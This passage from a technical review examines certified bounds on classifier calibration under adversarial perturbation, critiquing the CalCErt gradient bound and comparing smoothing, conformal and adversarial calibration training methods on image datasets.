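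The mean worst gap is a valid bound for any bins, including bins with equal numbers of predictions. Without bins, it is the exact worst case over the intervals, because an attacker can prevent all cancelling by giving right predictions a confidence of 0.6000 and wrong ones 0.6001. For the classifier that always has confidence 0.90, such tiny changes raise the unbinned error from 0 to 0.18. This increase mostly reflects how sensitive the unbinned measure is to tiny changes in confidence, which is a good reason to use bins or some other smoothing.

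The mean worst gap also gives a guarantee for future inputs. Hoeffding's inequality applies because the mean is an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1, one per image. With 2,000 certified images and a failure probability of 0.001, the average for all certifiable images of the same kind is at most 0.042 higher, plus a few thousandths for images whose certificates fail. The calibration error never exceeds the mean gap, so the same limit holds for the calibration error of future certified inputs under attack. This limit is loose because the mean gap ignores all cancelling between gaps of opposite sign. For the classifier with confidence 0.90 and an interval of 0.82 to 0.925, it is about 0.30, while the worst five-bin ECE on the test set is 0.08.

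### Bounds for future inputs without an attacker

A sharper bound on future inputs has to account for cancelling, which is hard even without an attack. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* for classifiers with a yes-or-no outcome. The top-label setting has the same form, with "the prediction is correct" as the outcome. The goal is to bound the average of $|s - \eta(s)|$ over all future inputs, where $\eta(s)$ is the true frequency of "yes" among inputs with score $s$.

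No method can do this without an assumption about $\eta$. Ciosek and colleagues cite a proof that continuity is not enough, because for some continuous $\eta$, every estimator stays wrong by a fixed amount no matter how much data it gets. They offer two solutions.

The first method assumes a limit $V$ on the total variation of $\eta$, which is the sum of all its rises and falls. If a higher score never means a lower frequency of "yes", then $\eta$ never falls and $V = 1$ is enough. The method splits the data in two and fits a step function to the outcomes in one part, penalizing the size of the steps. Each flat stretch works as a bin whose edges come from the data. On the other part, the method measures the average distance between the scores and the step function, then adds margins for fitting and sampling errors.

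The second way is to have the classifier output a random value close to its score, drawn from a narrow distribution of width $h$, instead of the score itself. The slope of $\eta$ is then at most $1/(2h)$ and its second derivative at most $3/(2h^2)$, whatever $\eta$ was before. At $h = 2^{-6}$, or about 0.016, the slope is at most 32. Ciosek and colleagues tested this width on film reviews, spam detection and CIFAR images, and found that the scores ranked "yes" above "no" almost as well as before. Because $\eta$ is now smooth, they can estimate it by a weighted average of nearby outcomes and compute a limit on the error.

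They compared the methods on four artificial problems where they knew the true calibration error. Among the methods with a proof, the estimate after perturbation did best. The ordinary binned ECE was very competitive on three problems, but on the fourth its error stayed large at every sample size. Even the best certified bound needs about ten million samples to come within 0.01 to 0.02 of the true error. Its theoretical error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as many samples. Extrapolating down to 2,000 samples gives an error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

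An attack can make high confidences correct less often than low ones, which would break the first method's assumption. The second method's slope limit would still hold if the classifier added noise to its score after the attack, and the noise would also blur the difference between 0.6000 and 0.6001. But the proof requires a sample of the scores that the classifier will produce. Under attack, a bound would have to hold for every permitted shift of the scores at once, a case that Ciosek and colleagues do not address.

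### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction does have guarantees for future inputs under attack, but for a different quantity, which is how often a set of predicted labels contains the right one. Suppose there are 999 held-out images, each with a score of 1 minus the averaged score of its true label. For a 90% guarantee, the threshold is the 900th smallest of these scores. The set for a new image contains every label for which 1 minus the averaged score is at most the threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, the set contains all labels with an averaged score of at least 0.30. The set contains the right label with probability at least 90%, provided that the new image comes from the same source as the held-out ones.

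An attack violates this condition. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) restores the guarantee by raising the threshold by $R/\sigma$ on the inverse normal scale. An attack can move an averaged score by at most that amount, the same fact that underlies the mean-based bound, so a correct label that passed the old threshold before the attack must pass the new one after it. At $\sigma = 0.25$ and $R = 0.125$, the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.85, and the set now holds every label with an averaged score of at least 0.15.

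Yan and colleagues found the sampling gap in this method. Their repair uses the sampled average as the score, which is allowed because the held-out and new images get their averages in the same way. It then adds the two Hoeffding margins. With 1,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001 for each margin, the set in the example has to include every label with an averaged score of at least 0.06. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the repaired method's sets contained every label, so they were always correct but useless. Yan and colleagues then reshaped the scores and changed the training, which shrank the sets by factors of up to 4.36, 5.46 and 16.9 respectively.

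The proof is simpler for coverage than for calibration. Whether an image's prediction set contains the right label depends only on that image's score and a common threshold, so averaging the bounds for each image gives a bound on coverage. The ECE is harder to bound because it depends on which predictions share a bin.

Coverage also doesn't measure calibration. Yan and colleagues prove that applying any increasing function to the scores leaves ordinary conformal sets unchanged. The sets therefore cover the right label 90% of the time whether labels scored 0.9 are correct 90% or 60% of the time.

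Later methods bound the scores differently or change the guarantee. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) keeps smoothing and bounds the worst change in the smoothed scores. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) replaces smoothing with programs that propagate the perturbation ball through the network, so it also works for other norms. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) uses smoothing but needs less computation.

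*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy per image but gives a weaker guarantee than earlier methods. With those methods, a correct label that was in the prediction set before the attack stays there. With a single copy, the set contains the correct label at the promised rate only on average over the noise, and an attacker who knew the noise in advance could push coverage below that rate.

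*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* makes a similar trade for label certificates. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing used 1,950 noisy copies per image and certified 70% of the images. A substitute test that used one copy approved 56%. In this experiment, the method limited how often the test would approve a label changed by an attack to 5% over future inputs. That limit applies to the average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a user's own calibration set can be higher.

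## A bin-by-bin bound from local gradients

CalCErt, which Fillioux and colleagues published in October 2026, works with any differentiable pretrained classifier. Unlike randomized smoothing, it does not change the network or use noisy copies of the input. It returns a separate bound for each confidence bin, so users can see in which confidence range an attack might do the most harm.

### The three parts of the bound

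The method starts with the gradient of the confidence $z(x)$, which lists how fast the confidence changes as each pixel value changes. The length of this list, the gradient norm, is the steepest rate of change at $x$. Multiplying it by the perturbation radius $R$ gives an estimate of how far an attacker could move the confidence:

$$|z(x + \delta) - z(x)| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla z(x)\|_2 \, R$$

With a gradient norm of 0.2 and $R = 0.1$, the estimate is 0.02.

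Next, the method shrinks each bin and counts only the predictions inside the smaller range, which should stay in the original bin under attack. If every prediction between 0.8 and 0.9 has a gradient norm of 0.2, only those between 0.82 and 0.88 count.

The bound on the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in bin $m$ is then a sum of three parts:

$$\text{gap}_m \;\le\; \underbrace{\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|}_{\text{gap without an attack}} + \underbrace{\epsilon}_{\text{Hoeffding term}} + \underbrace{\hat{L}_m R}_{\text{attack}}$$

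Here $\hat{L}_m$ is the bin's slope limit, estimated from the gradient norms, and $\epsilon$ covers the sampling error in the first part. Suppose the counted predictions have a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80, so the first part is 0.05. With 500 images and a failure probability of 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.06. A gradient norm of 0.2 adds another 0.02, which brings the bound to 0.13.

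### What the experiments found

Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images. It has 12 two-dimensional datasets, including chest X-rays and retinal scans, and *MedMNIST v2* provides official training, validation and test sets for each. The study used four backbones (pretrained networks), including a ResNet-18 and Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

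They computed the bounds on the validation images with $R = 0.1$ and checked them on the test images under random noise and four standard attacks that follow the gradient of the classification loss. FGSM takes a single step, and RFGSM takes a random step before it. BIM and PGD take many small steps, and PGD starts from a random point.

On familiar data, CalCErt's bound was at least as large as the measured gap in 90% to 99% of bins, while the simpler baseline bounds held in roughly a third to a half. For the Vision Transformers, however, CalCErt's bound was about 0.3 to 0.5 above the true gap.

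The check on shifted data, where the test images differ systematically from the validation images, went much worse. For ResNet-18, the shares of bins in which the bound held were:

| Perturbation | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 99% | 57% |
| FGSM | 95% | 27% |
| BIM | 95% | 50% |
| RFGSM | 95% | 23% |
| PGD | 95% | 23% |

The bound fails in 43% of bins under random noise, which suggests that the shift alone causes many of the failures. This is unsurprising, since the bound doesn't account for the shift. Its first part measures the gap on the old data, and Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the new images come from the same source.

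The results on familiar data also depend on how strong the attacks were. As originally designed, the four attacks are meant to make the network mislabel inputs, and none searches for the confidences that maximize a bin's gap. This matters because the harm done by the label-preserving attacks of Emde and colleagues depended on which score they changed and in which direction. A bound that holds under the five perturbations might therefore fail under an attack on calibration.

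The radius is also small. On a 28 × 28 colour image with pixel values between 0 and 1, spreading a change of length 0.1 evenly moves each value by about half a step on the 0 to 255 scale.

### What a loose bound can tell a user

Whatever the attacker does, the calibration gap cannot exceed 0.6 in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, or 1 in the bin from 0.9 to 1.0. Such limits exist for every bin and require no data, so the share of bins in which a bound holds means little unless we also know how far the bound lies above the true gap.

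Suppose the true gap under attack is 0.1 and the bound is 0.4 higher, at 0.5. In the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, this is hardly better than the trivial limit of 0.6. It is more informative in the top bin. If the bound is valid, predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 are still right at least 40% of the time under attack, which rules out an attacker who makes nearly all of them wrong. But a hospital can't tell from the bound whether those predictions are right 90% of the time or 50%, and it needs to know that to decide whether to skip a doctor's review.

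A bound this loose is also a poor basis for choosing between two networks. A difference of 0.1 between their bounds could come from the gradient term alone, even if an attack would harm both equally.

The failures are harder to interpret. The bound is 0.3 to 0.5 too high on average and still fails in up to 10% of bins, so its quality must vary widely from bin to bin. Some failures may be due to chance, because a bin with five test images can show a large gap by chance alone. In others, the attack may have moved the confidence much further than expected from the gradient.

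### One gradient does not cover a ball

If the predicted label of a two-label classifier has a logit lead of 4, its confidence is 0.982. If that lead falls by 40 for each unit of distance the input moves in some direction, the gradient norm of the confidence is 0.982 × 0.018 × 40 ≈ 0.71.

| Distance moved | Logit lead | True drop in confidence | Drop that the gradient allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
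| 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.075 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

At $R = 0.1$ the method bounds the drop in confidence at 0.07, but the true drop is 0.48. The softmax is nearly flat at high confidence and steepest at 0.5, where the confidence changes 14 times as fast as at the unperturbed input. With bins of width 0.1, the method also keeps this prediction in the top bin, because 0.982 − 0.07 is above 0.9, although the attacker can lower the confidence to 0.5.

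A valid bound needs the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball, as Jordan and Dimakis prove for a broad class of functions in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020). They computed this maximum exactly for tiny networks with three hidden layers and compared common estimates against it. The largest gradient norm among many randomly chosen points was too low by an average of 42% for networks that tell a handwritten 1 from a 7, and 33% for networks trained on artificial data. CalCErt uses the gradient at only one point, the unattacked image. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses gradient norms at data points only as a lower bound.

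Provable upper limits were too high. FastLip, a fast method, overestimated by 63% on the handwritten digits and 388% on the artificial data. The exact method took about a minute per digit network, and its running time can grow exponentially with network size. Jordan and Dimakis also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast algorithm can guarantee a close approximation for every ReLU network when the input distance is $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$. A bound that can be computed quickly for any pretrained network therefore cannot be both tight and guaranteed.

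The CLEVER score, the earlier estimate of local slope from sampled gradients, drew the same objection. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) wrote that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample rounds each pixel value to one of 255 steps before passing it to an ordinary network. The network is about as easy to attack as before, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so its CLEVER score indicates extreme robustness. Replacing the jumps between steps with very steep ramps makes the function continuous, but the gradient is still zero at nearly every point. In CalCErt, the attack term for such a network would usually be zero.

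*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) defends the CLEVER score on two grounds. CLEVER uses logits, which do not flatten out the way probabilities do near 1. It also takes gradients at many randomly perturbed images, so some are likely to fall outside a small flat region. Neither defense applies to CalCErt, which differentiates the softmax confidence at a single point.

Overconfident networks are the worst case for this reason. If we divide the logits in the example by a temperature of 0.1, the lead becomes 40 and the gradient norm drops to about $10^{-15}$. The attack term becomes negligible, yet an attacker can still lower the confidence to 0.5 with a move of only 0.1. The first part of the bound would include any overconfidence on ordinary images, but not this drop in confidence.

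### Flipped labels and new arrivals

The gap in a bin depends on accuracy as well as confidence, but the bound does not limit how far an attacker can change the accuracy. Emde and colleagues require a label certificate for every image before they bound calibration. Hoeffding's inequality cannot replace that certificate, because it covers the difference between a sample and its population, and an attacker changes the population.

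If a true slope limit keeps a prediction's confidence above 0.5, the label cannot change. The estimated limit does not guarantee this, as the example with the logit lead of 4 shows.

When confidence is below 0.5, the predicted label can flip even if the slope limit is correct. Several MedMNIST tasks have enough labels for this, including one with nine types of tissue. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.45, of which 45 are right, and the second label always scores 0.44. If the two scores have gradients of norm 0.1 in opposite directions, an attacker can swap the labels at $R = 0.1$ while the confidence barely moves. Flipping the 45 right predictions and leaving the wrong ones alone lowers accuracy from 45% to zero and raises the gap from 0 to 0.45. The bound is 0.15, the sum of the original gap of 0, a Hoeffding term of 0.14 (with a failure probability of 0.05) and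 a gradient term of 0.01.

Another difficulty is that shrinking the bins keeps the counted predictions inside but does not stop others from entering. Say the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has 50 counted predictions with confidence 0.85, of which 42 are right, and the bin below has 250 predictions with confidence 0.795, of which 50 are wrong. Both bins are nearly calibrated. If an attacker raises the confidence of those 50 wrong predictions to 0.80, they move into the upper bin, whose accuracy drops to 42% while its mean confidence is 0.825. The gap between accuracy and mean confidence rises from 0.01 to about 0.40, although no confidence moved by more than 0.005. The bound can at best describe a fixed group of predictions, whereas the certified calibration error lets predictions change bins.

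### A Hoeffding term for too many images

The sampling part also has a weakness, because Fillioux and colleagues use one global Hoeffding term for all the bins, but each bin's accuracy is an average over only the images in that bin. The table compares a term for the whole validation set with a term for a bin that holds a tenth of it, using the set sizes that *MedAlmighty* lists and a failure probability of 0.05.

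| Dataset | Validation images | Term for the whole set | Term for a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaMNIST | 120 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 524 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| DermaMNIST | 1,003 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| PathMNIST | 10,004 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

For the retinal images, dividing the failure probability among ten such bins to cover them all at once would raise the 0.39 to 0.50. This problem is easy to fix, unlike the gradient problem, but the fix would make the bound even looser on the small datasets.

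### What Fillioux and colleagues claim

They describe the gradient step as a first-order approximation, which treats the confidence as a straight line around each image. They also call the work exploratory, with a goal "not to provide a definitive solution". On this reading, CalCErt forecasts with little compute how badly calibration might suffer under a small attack, and on familiar data the forecast was usually high enough. But they also write in the abstract that the method "certifies" calibration and derives upper bounds on the worst case, which their argument does not support.

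They acknowledge that steep networks can make the bound vacuous. They say proven alternatives are either very loose, like the product of the layers' slope limits, or too slow for modern networks. Training a network to have gentler slopes would tighten the bound, but they rule this out because their method is for networks that are already trained. They also say that the bound does not guarantee accuracy under attack, and leave a joint guarantee to future work.

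Fillioux and colleagues wrongly state that randomized smoothing gives no guarantee on confidence. Kumar and colleagues proved such guarantees in 2020, and Emde and colleagues later built their worst-case calibration bounds on them. *CalCErt* cites the original smoothing paper by Cohen and colleagues but neither of these two papers.

For a smoothed classifier with an averaged score of 0.982, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $R = 0.1$, the mean-based bound guarantees that the score stays above 0.955, ignoring sampling error. The score can therefore drop by at most 0.027, less than half of what the single gradient allowed for the unsmoothed network in the example above. This holds however the base classifier behaves elsewhere in the ball. The method requires many noisy copies of each input and a base classifier that can handle them, and a hospital with an ordinary pretrained network may not have such a classifier.

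## Training models for better certified calibration

Training the base classifier can tighten the bounds, because the smoothing formulas are fixed but the scores that go into them come from that classifier. Scores that stay steady under noise give narrow intervals, and if they also match the accuracy, the worst-case calibration error is low. The table shows three classifiers at $\sigma = R = 0.25$, with 100,000 noisy copies per image and five equal bins.

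| Scores on the noisy copies | Accuracy | Certified interval | Worst-case ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 90% of copies, 0 on the rest | 90% | 0.60 to 0.99 | 0.46 |
| between 0.88 and 0.92 on every copy | 90% | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.08 |
| between 0.88 and 0.92 on every copy | 60% | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.33 |

Fillioux and colleagues suggest that spectral normalisation, which limits the steepness of each layer, and Jacobian penalties, which add the size of the gradient to the training loss, could help slope-based bounds such as CalCErt's. Ciosek and colleagues adapt the loss to the random noise they add to a classifier's output, with almost no overhead, but their bound assumes no attacker. Training methods for smoothed classifiers build on training with noisy images.

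### Adding attacks to the noise

When Cohen and colleagues train on noisy images, they minimise the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the score that the network gives the true label. Salman and colleagues add an attack to this training and call the method SmoothAdv. For a training image $x$ with true label $y$, they look for the input within a distance $R_{\text{train}}$ that gives this label the lowest averaged score:

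$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\|_2 \le R_{\text{train}}} \; -\log\left( \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_y(x' + \varepsilon_j) \right)$$

Here $h_y$ is the base classifier's score for the true label and $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_m$ are random noise patterns. The logarithm has to come after the average. Suppose one perturbation gives the true label a score of 0.4 on every noisy copy, while another gives it 0.9 on half the copies and 0.01 on the other half. Averaging the logarithms makes the second perturbation look more harmful, with a loss of 2.36 against 0.92. But it harms the smoothed classifier less, because its average score is 0.455 rather than 0.4. According to Salman and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues had tried attacks that average the logarithms and found them ineffective.

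For each image, SmoothAdv draws one to eight noise patterns and attacks the image with up to ten gradient steps, using the same patterns at every step. It then adds those patterns to the attacked image and trains the network to predict the true label from the noisy copies. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier directly, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy after smoothing.

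On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv raised the best certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. On ImageNet, the best certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at 0.5. Salman and colleagues stress that the training is a heuristic and guarantees nothing by itself. The guarantee comes from certifying the smoothed classifier afterwards, as it does for every training method below.

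More certified labels do not mean better certified calibration. Emde and colleagues measured the approximate certified calibration error (ACCE) and the certified Brier score for 22 of Salman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. Three of these have $\sigma = 0.5$ and differ only in the size of the training attack. At a radius of 1.0 they compare as follows:

| Training attack size | Certified accuracy | ACCE | Certified Brier score |
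|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32.6% | 0.510 | 0.287 |
| 1.0 | 36.1% | 0.564 | 0.363 |
| 2.0 | 37.2% | 0.646 | 0.465 |

Doubling the attack size from 1.0 to 2.0 gained one point of certified accuracy and cost eight points of ACCE.

### SmoothMix

In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) train against overconfidence, measured by vote share, but their aim is a larger certified radius. They attacked CIFAR-10 test images on a network smoothed at $\sigma = 0.5$. The true label's average vote share fell from 66% on clean images to 11% after a perturbation of length 5.0, while the strongest wrong label had 82%. A share of 0.66 certifies a radius of 0.21, and a share of 0.82 certifies 0.46. The wrong label therefore covers a wide region around the attacked image, which can push the decision boundary closer to the original image.

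SmoothMix lowers the scores on the way to such images:

1. Starting from a training image $x$, take a few gradient steps that lower the true label's averaged score, with no explicit limit on the distance. For CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$ this means four steps of length 1.0. Call the result $\tilde{x}$.
2. Draw a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1/2 and mix the two images into $(1 - \lambda)x + \lambda\tilde{x}$.
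3. Mix the targets in the same proportion, combining the averaged scores at $x$ with a uniform score of $1/K$ for each of the $K$ labels.
4. Add the cross-entropy on noisy copies of the mixed image to the ordinary training loss.

If there are ten labels, the averaged score for the true label is 0.9, and $\lambda = 0.4$, then the target for that label is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Jeong and colleagues keep $\lambda$ below 1/2 because some attacked images still show the original object, and a uniform target would be wrong for those images.

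The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results at $\sigma = 0.5$. The average certified radius counts a wrong prediction as zero.

| Training | Average certified radius | Accuracy at r = 0 | at r = 1.0 | at r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.525 | 65.7% | 22.0% | 3.9% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 33.7% | 12.9% |
| Consistency | 0.720 | 64.3% | 36.2% | 16.1% |
| SmoothMix | 0.715 | 65.0% | 34.5% | 18.1% |
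| SmoothMix with a one-step attack | 0.737 | 61.8% | 37.2% | 19.8% |

The consistency method penalises differences between the scores on noisy copies of an input. This should also narrow the confidence intervals, but the comparison covers only label certificates.

In their SmoothMix study, Jeong and colleagues report better "calibration between clean and adversarial examples". By this they mean that the predicted label changes at a different point on the straight line from an image to its attacked version. This does not measure whether confidence matches accuracy. Emde and colleagues also note that the study does not examine confidence as a measure of uncertainty.

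### Adversarial calibration training

The usual adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss but does not directly enforce calibration under perturbation, as *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Emde and colleagues therefore replace the attack. Their adversarial calibration training (ACT) perturbs the training images so as to worsen calibration, and then trains the network to give the true labels high scores on the perturbed images. Write $\bar{f}_\theta$ for the averaged scores of a network with weights $\theta$. The objective has two levels:

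$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\bigl(\bar{f}_\theta(x_i + \delta_i^*), \, y_i\bigr) \quad \text{where} \quad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le R_{\text{train}}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}\bigl(\bar{f}_\theta(x_1 + \delta_1), \dots, \bar{f}_\theta(x_n + \delta_n)\bigr)$$

The outer loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the same cross-entropy as in SmoothAdv. Only the inner loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$ is new, and it comes in two versions.

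The Brier-ACT attack uses the Brier score. With two labels, it pushes every image in exactly the same direction as SmoothAdv. If the true label's averaged score is $p$, the squared gap between confidence and correctness is $(1 - p)^2$ whether the prediction is right or wrong, and both this and the cross-entropy grow as $p$ falls. The two attacks can differ only with more than two labels, so Brier-ACT probably does not behave very differently from SmoothAdv.

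ACCE-ACT uses the ECE, so whether its attack raises or lowers a prediction's confidence depends on the other images in the bin. Suppose ten predictions have confidence 0.7 and nine of them are right, so the bin is underconfident. If no prediction can leave the bin, SmoothAdv would raise the confidence of the wrong one, which brings the bin's mean confidence closer to its accuracy. The ECE attack lowers that prediction's confidence instead, which widens the gap.

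To find this attack, Emde and colleagues adapt the solver that computes the ACCE. The evaluation solver searches over confidences and bins, while the training version searches over perturbations and bins, and the network turns each perturbation into a confidence. For one batch it works like this:

1. Set every perturbation to zero and give each image an equal share of every bin.
2. Run the network on a few noisy copies of each image. Record which predictions are right and, from a rough mean-based interval, which bins each prediction can reach. Both records stay fixed for the rest of the batch.
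3. Move every perturbation one gradient step in the direction that raises the ECE, and shorten it if it exceeds $R_{\text{train}}$.
4. Update the bin assignments and the penalties, as in the evaluation solver.
5. Recompute the averaged scores and return to step 3, for between 1 and 20 rounds in all.
6. Update the network's weights with the cross-entropy on the perturbed images.

The confidences no longer need a separate penalty, because the network produced them. The search allows the label to change, so the training attack is less constrained than the one in the ACCE.

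Steps 3 and 5 require passes through the network and take nearly all the time. The bookkeeping for the bins takes little, and ACCE-ACT ran on average only 3.4% slower than SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 and 2.6% slower on ImageNet. ACCE-ACT needs large batches because the ECE is computed over a set of predictions. A batch of 256 images spread evenly over 15 bins would put about 17 in each. Emde and colleagues used batches of 2,048 for ACCE-ACT and 256 for Brier-ACT.

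### Results on CIFAR-10

Emde and colleagues fine-tuned seven of Salman and colleagues' networks that combined high certified accuracy with a low ACCE at some radius. They trained each for 10 epochs (passes through the training data). For each method, they repeated this with 16 combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the number of attack steps. They then certified every network with 100,000 noisy copies per image and the distribution-based interval. Fine-tuning took about 350 GPU hours across all datasets, and certifying the fine-tuned networks took 2,200.

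For each radius, Emde and colleagues considered only networks whose certified accuracy was within three points of the highest, and reported the best ACCE and the best certified Brier score among them. Each table cell gives the ACCE, then the certified Brier score in brackets, and the two can come from different networks. The second row is an ablation from the appendix, in which they fine-tuned the same networks with plain SmoothAdv.

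| Training | R = 0.05 | R = 0.20 | R = 0.50 | R = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of certified accuracy | 83–86% | 74–78% | 56–59% | 35–38% |
| SmoothAdv, not fine-tuned | 0.109 (0.087) | 0.278 (0.109) | 0.493 (0.289) | 0.564 (0.363) |
| SmoothAdv, fine-tuned | 0.100 (0.081) | 0.272 (0.101) | 0.427 (0.209) | 0.517 (0.319) |
| Brier-ACT | 0.100 (0.081) | 0.271 (0.102) | 0.413 (0.194) | 0.521 (0.325) |
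| ACCE-ACT | 0.101 (0.088) | 0.272 (0.107) | 0.422 (0.209) | 0.471 (0.249) |

ACCE-ACT lowers the ACCE by nine points and the certified Brier score by 0.11 at a radius of 1.0. At radii of 0.05 and 0.20, it lowers the ACCE by less than one point.

About half of the nine-point drop in ACCE does not come from calibration attacks. Ten more epochs of plain SmoothAdv lower the ACCE from 0.564 to 0.517, and ACCE-ACT lowers it further to 0.471. Brier-ACT does no better than plain fine-tuning at this radius, as the two-label argument would suggest. Emde and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so some improvement from plain fine-tuning is not surprising.

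The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the calibration attack either. Plain fine-tuning used the same settings as Brier-ACT, with batches of 256 and one or four attack steps. ACCE-ACT used batches eight times as large and up to 20 steps. Some of the remaining gain could come from these differences, and a run of plain SmoothAdv with the larger batches and more attack steps would show how much.

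### The choice of networks

The seven fine-tuned networks produced 112 candidates for each method, compared with 22 for the row without fine-tuning. Emde and colleagues chose the best candidates using the same metrics and test images as in their reported results. The lowest of 112 noisy values tends to be lower than the lowest of 22, even if the methods are equally good. With at least 3,500 certified images at a radius of 1.0, noise from the choice of test images should be at most about one point. That is too small to explain a gain of nine points, but it is as large as the gains at 0.05 and 0.20.

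The cutoff for certified accuracy matters more. At a radius of 0.5, one of the original SmoothAdv networks has an ACCE of 0.413 and a certified Brier score of 0.195, nearly the same as the Brier-ACT result. Its certified accuracy is 55.2%, just below the 56% to 59% range. With a slightly lower cutoff, the eight-point gain in that column would disappear. The effect of fine-tuning at this radius is better described as one to four points more certified accuracy at the same calibration.

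The result at 1.0 is more convincing. The original network with the ACCE closest to ACCE-ACT's 0.471 has an ACCE of 0.467, but its certified accuracy is only 30.4%, compared with at least 35% after ACCE-ACT. Another original network, which just missed the 35% cutoff with a certified accuracy of 34.3%, has an ACCE of 0.528. Compared with that network, ACCE-ACT improves ACCE by six points instead of nine.

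### Whether the gain survives an exact calculation

ACCE values come from a solver that can stop short of the true maximum, so a lower ACCE after training could in principle mean only that the solver does worse on the trained network. The certified Brier score rules this out at the larger radii, because the ECE cannot exceed its square root. At a radius of 1.0, the ACCE-ACT network with a certified Brier score of 0.249 cannot have an ECE above 0.499 anywhere within its intervals. Every original network in the accuracy range has an ACCE of at least 0.564, and its true maximum is at least as high. ACCE-ACT therefore lowered the maximum by at least six points compared with these networks, and by nearly two compared with plain fine-tuning.

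The same argument confirms an improvement over the original networks in the range at 0.5, where the Brier-ACT limit is 0.440 against 0.493. It is inconclusive at 0.05 and 0.20, where the limits are far above the ACCE. It also relies on the distribution-based intervals, whose upper limits can be too low for some wrong predictions.

### Four more datasets

Emde and colleagues repeated the experiment on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They trained their own starting networks for the first three. The results at a radius of 1.0 are below, again with the certified Brier score in brackets.

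| Dataset | Certified accuracy | SmoothAdv, not fine-tuned | Brier-ACT | ACCE-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 60–63% | 0.480 (0.279) | 0.480 (0.273) | 0.438 (0.215) |
| SVHN | 27–30% | 0.602 (0.416) | 0.620 (0.443) | 0.497 (0.261) |
| CIFAR-100 | 15–18% | 0.605 (0.437) | 0.559 (0.370) | 0.531 (0.320) |
| ImageNet | 44–47% | 0.661 (0.458) | 0.643 (0.435) | 0.650 (0.444) |

The results on the three smaller datasets resemble those on CIFAR-10, with larger gains at small radii. At a radius of 0.20, ACCE-ACT lowers the ACCE by three to five points on each of them. But Emde and colleagues certified only 500 images for each of these datasets. On CIFAR-100 at a radius of 1.0, only 75 to 90 images are both certified and correctly classified, which is very few to spread over the bins. The baseline networks also had no further training, so it is unclear how much plain fine-tuning would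 have achieved.

On ImageNet the gains are only one to two points. A variant that adds the ECE under attack to the loss used to train the weights gave the best results at most radii, lowering the ACCE at a radius of 2.0 from 0.683 to 0.676. Emde and colleagues call this variant promising and leave it to future work, along with training a network towards the worst-case confidences.

On ImageNet, the number of noisy copies per image affected the ACCE much more than the training did. Emde and colleagues used 10,000 copies per image in this experiment to save time. When they certified what appear to be the same starting networks with 100,000 copies, the ACCE was 0.542 instead of 0.661 at a radius of 1.0, and 0.502 instead of 0.637 at 0.5.

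### What an ACCE of 0.47 means

Even with the best training method, the certificate allows confidence and accuracy to differ by up to 47 percentage points on average at a perturbation radius of 1.0. A hospital could not rely on such a classifier's confidence to decide which scans a doctor should see.

Part of this number does not depend on the network. An ideal classifier would always be right and give the true label a score of 1 on every noisy copy. With 100,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the distribution-based bound would still allow for 0.62% of the Gaussian cloud to score 0. At a radius of $2\sigma$, the lower limit on the classifier's confidence would be $\Phi(2.503 - 2) = 0.69$, so its ACCE would be 0.31, or 0.47 with 10,000 copies. The ImageNet radii of 0.5 and 1.0 both equal $2\sigma$, which probably explains why the extra copies helped so much. The Clopper–Pearson method would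 lower the ideal classifier's ACCE from 0.31 to about 0.04 without any training.

If images without a label certificate count as the worst possible errors, training lowers the bound over all CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0 only from about 0.84 to 0.81.

### Calibration against accuracy

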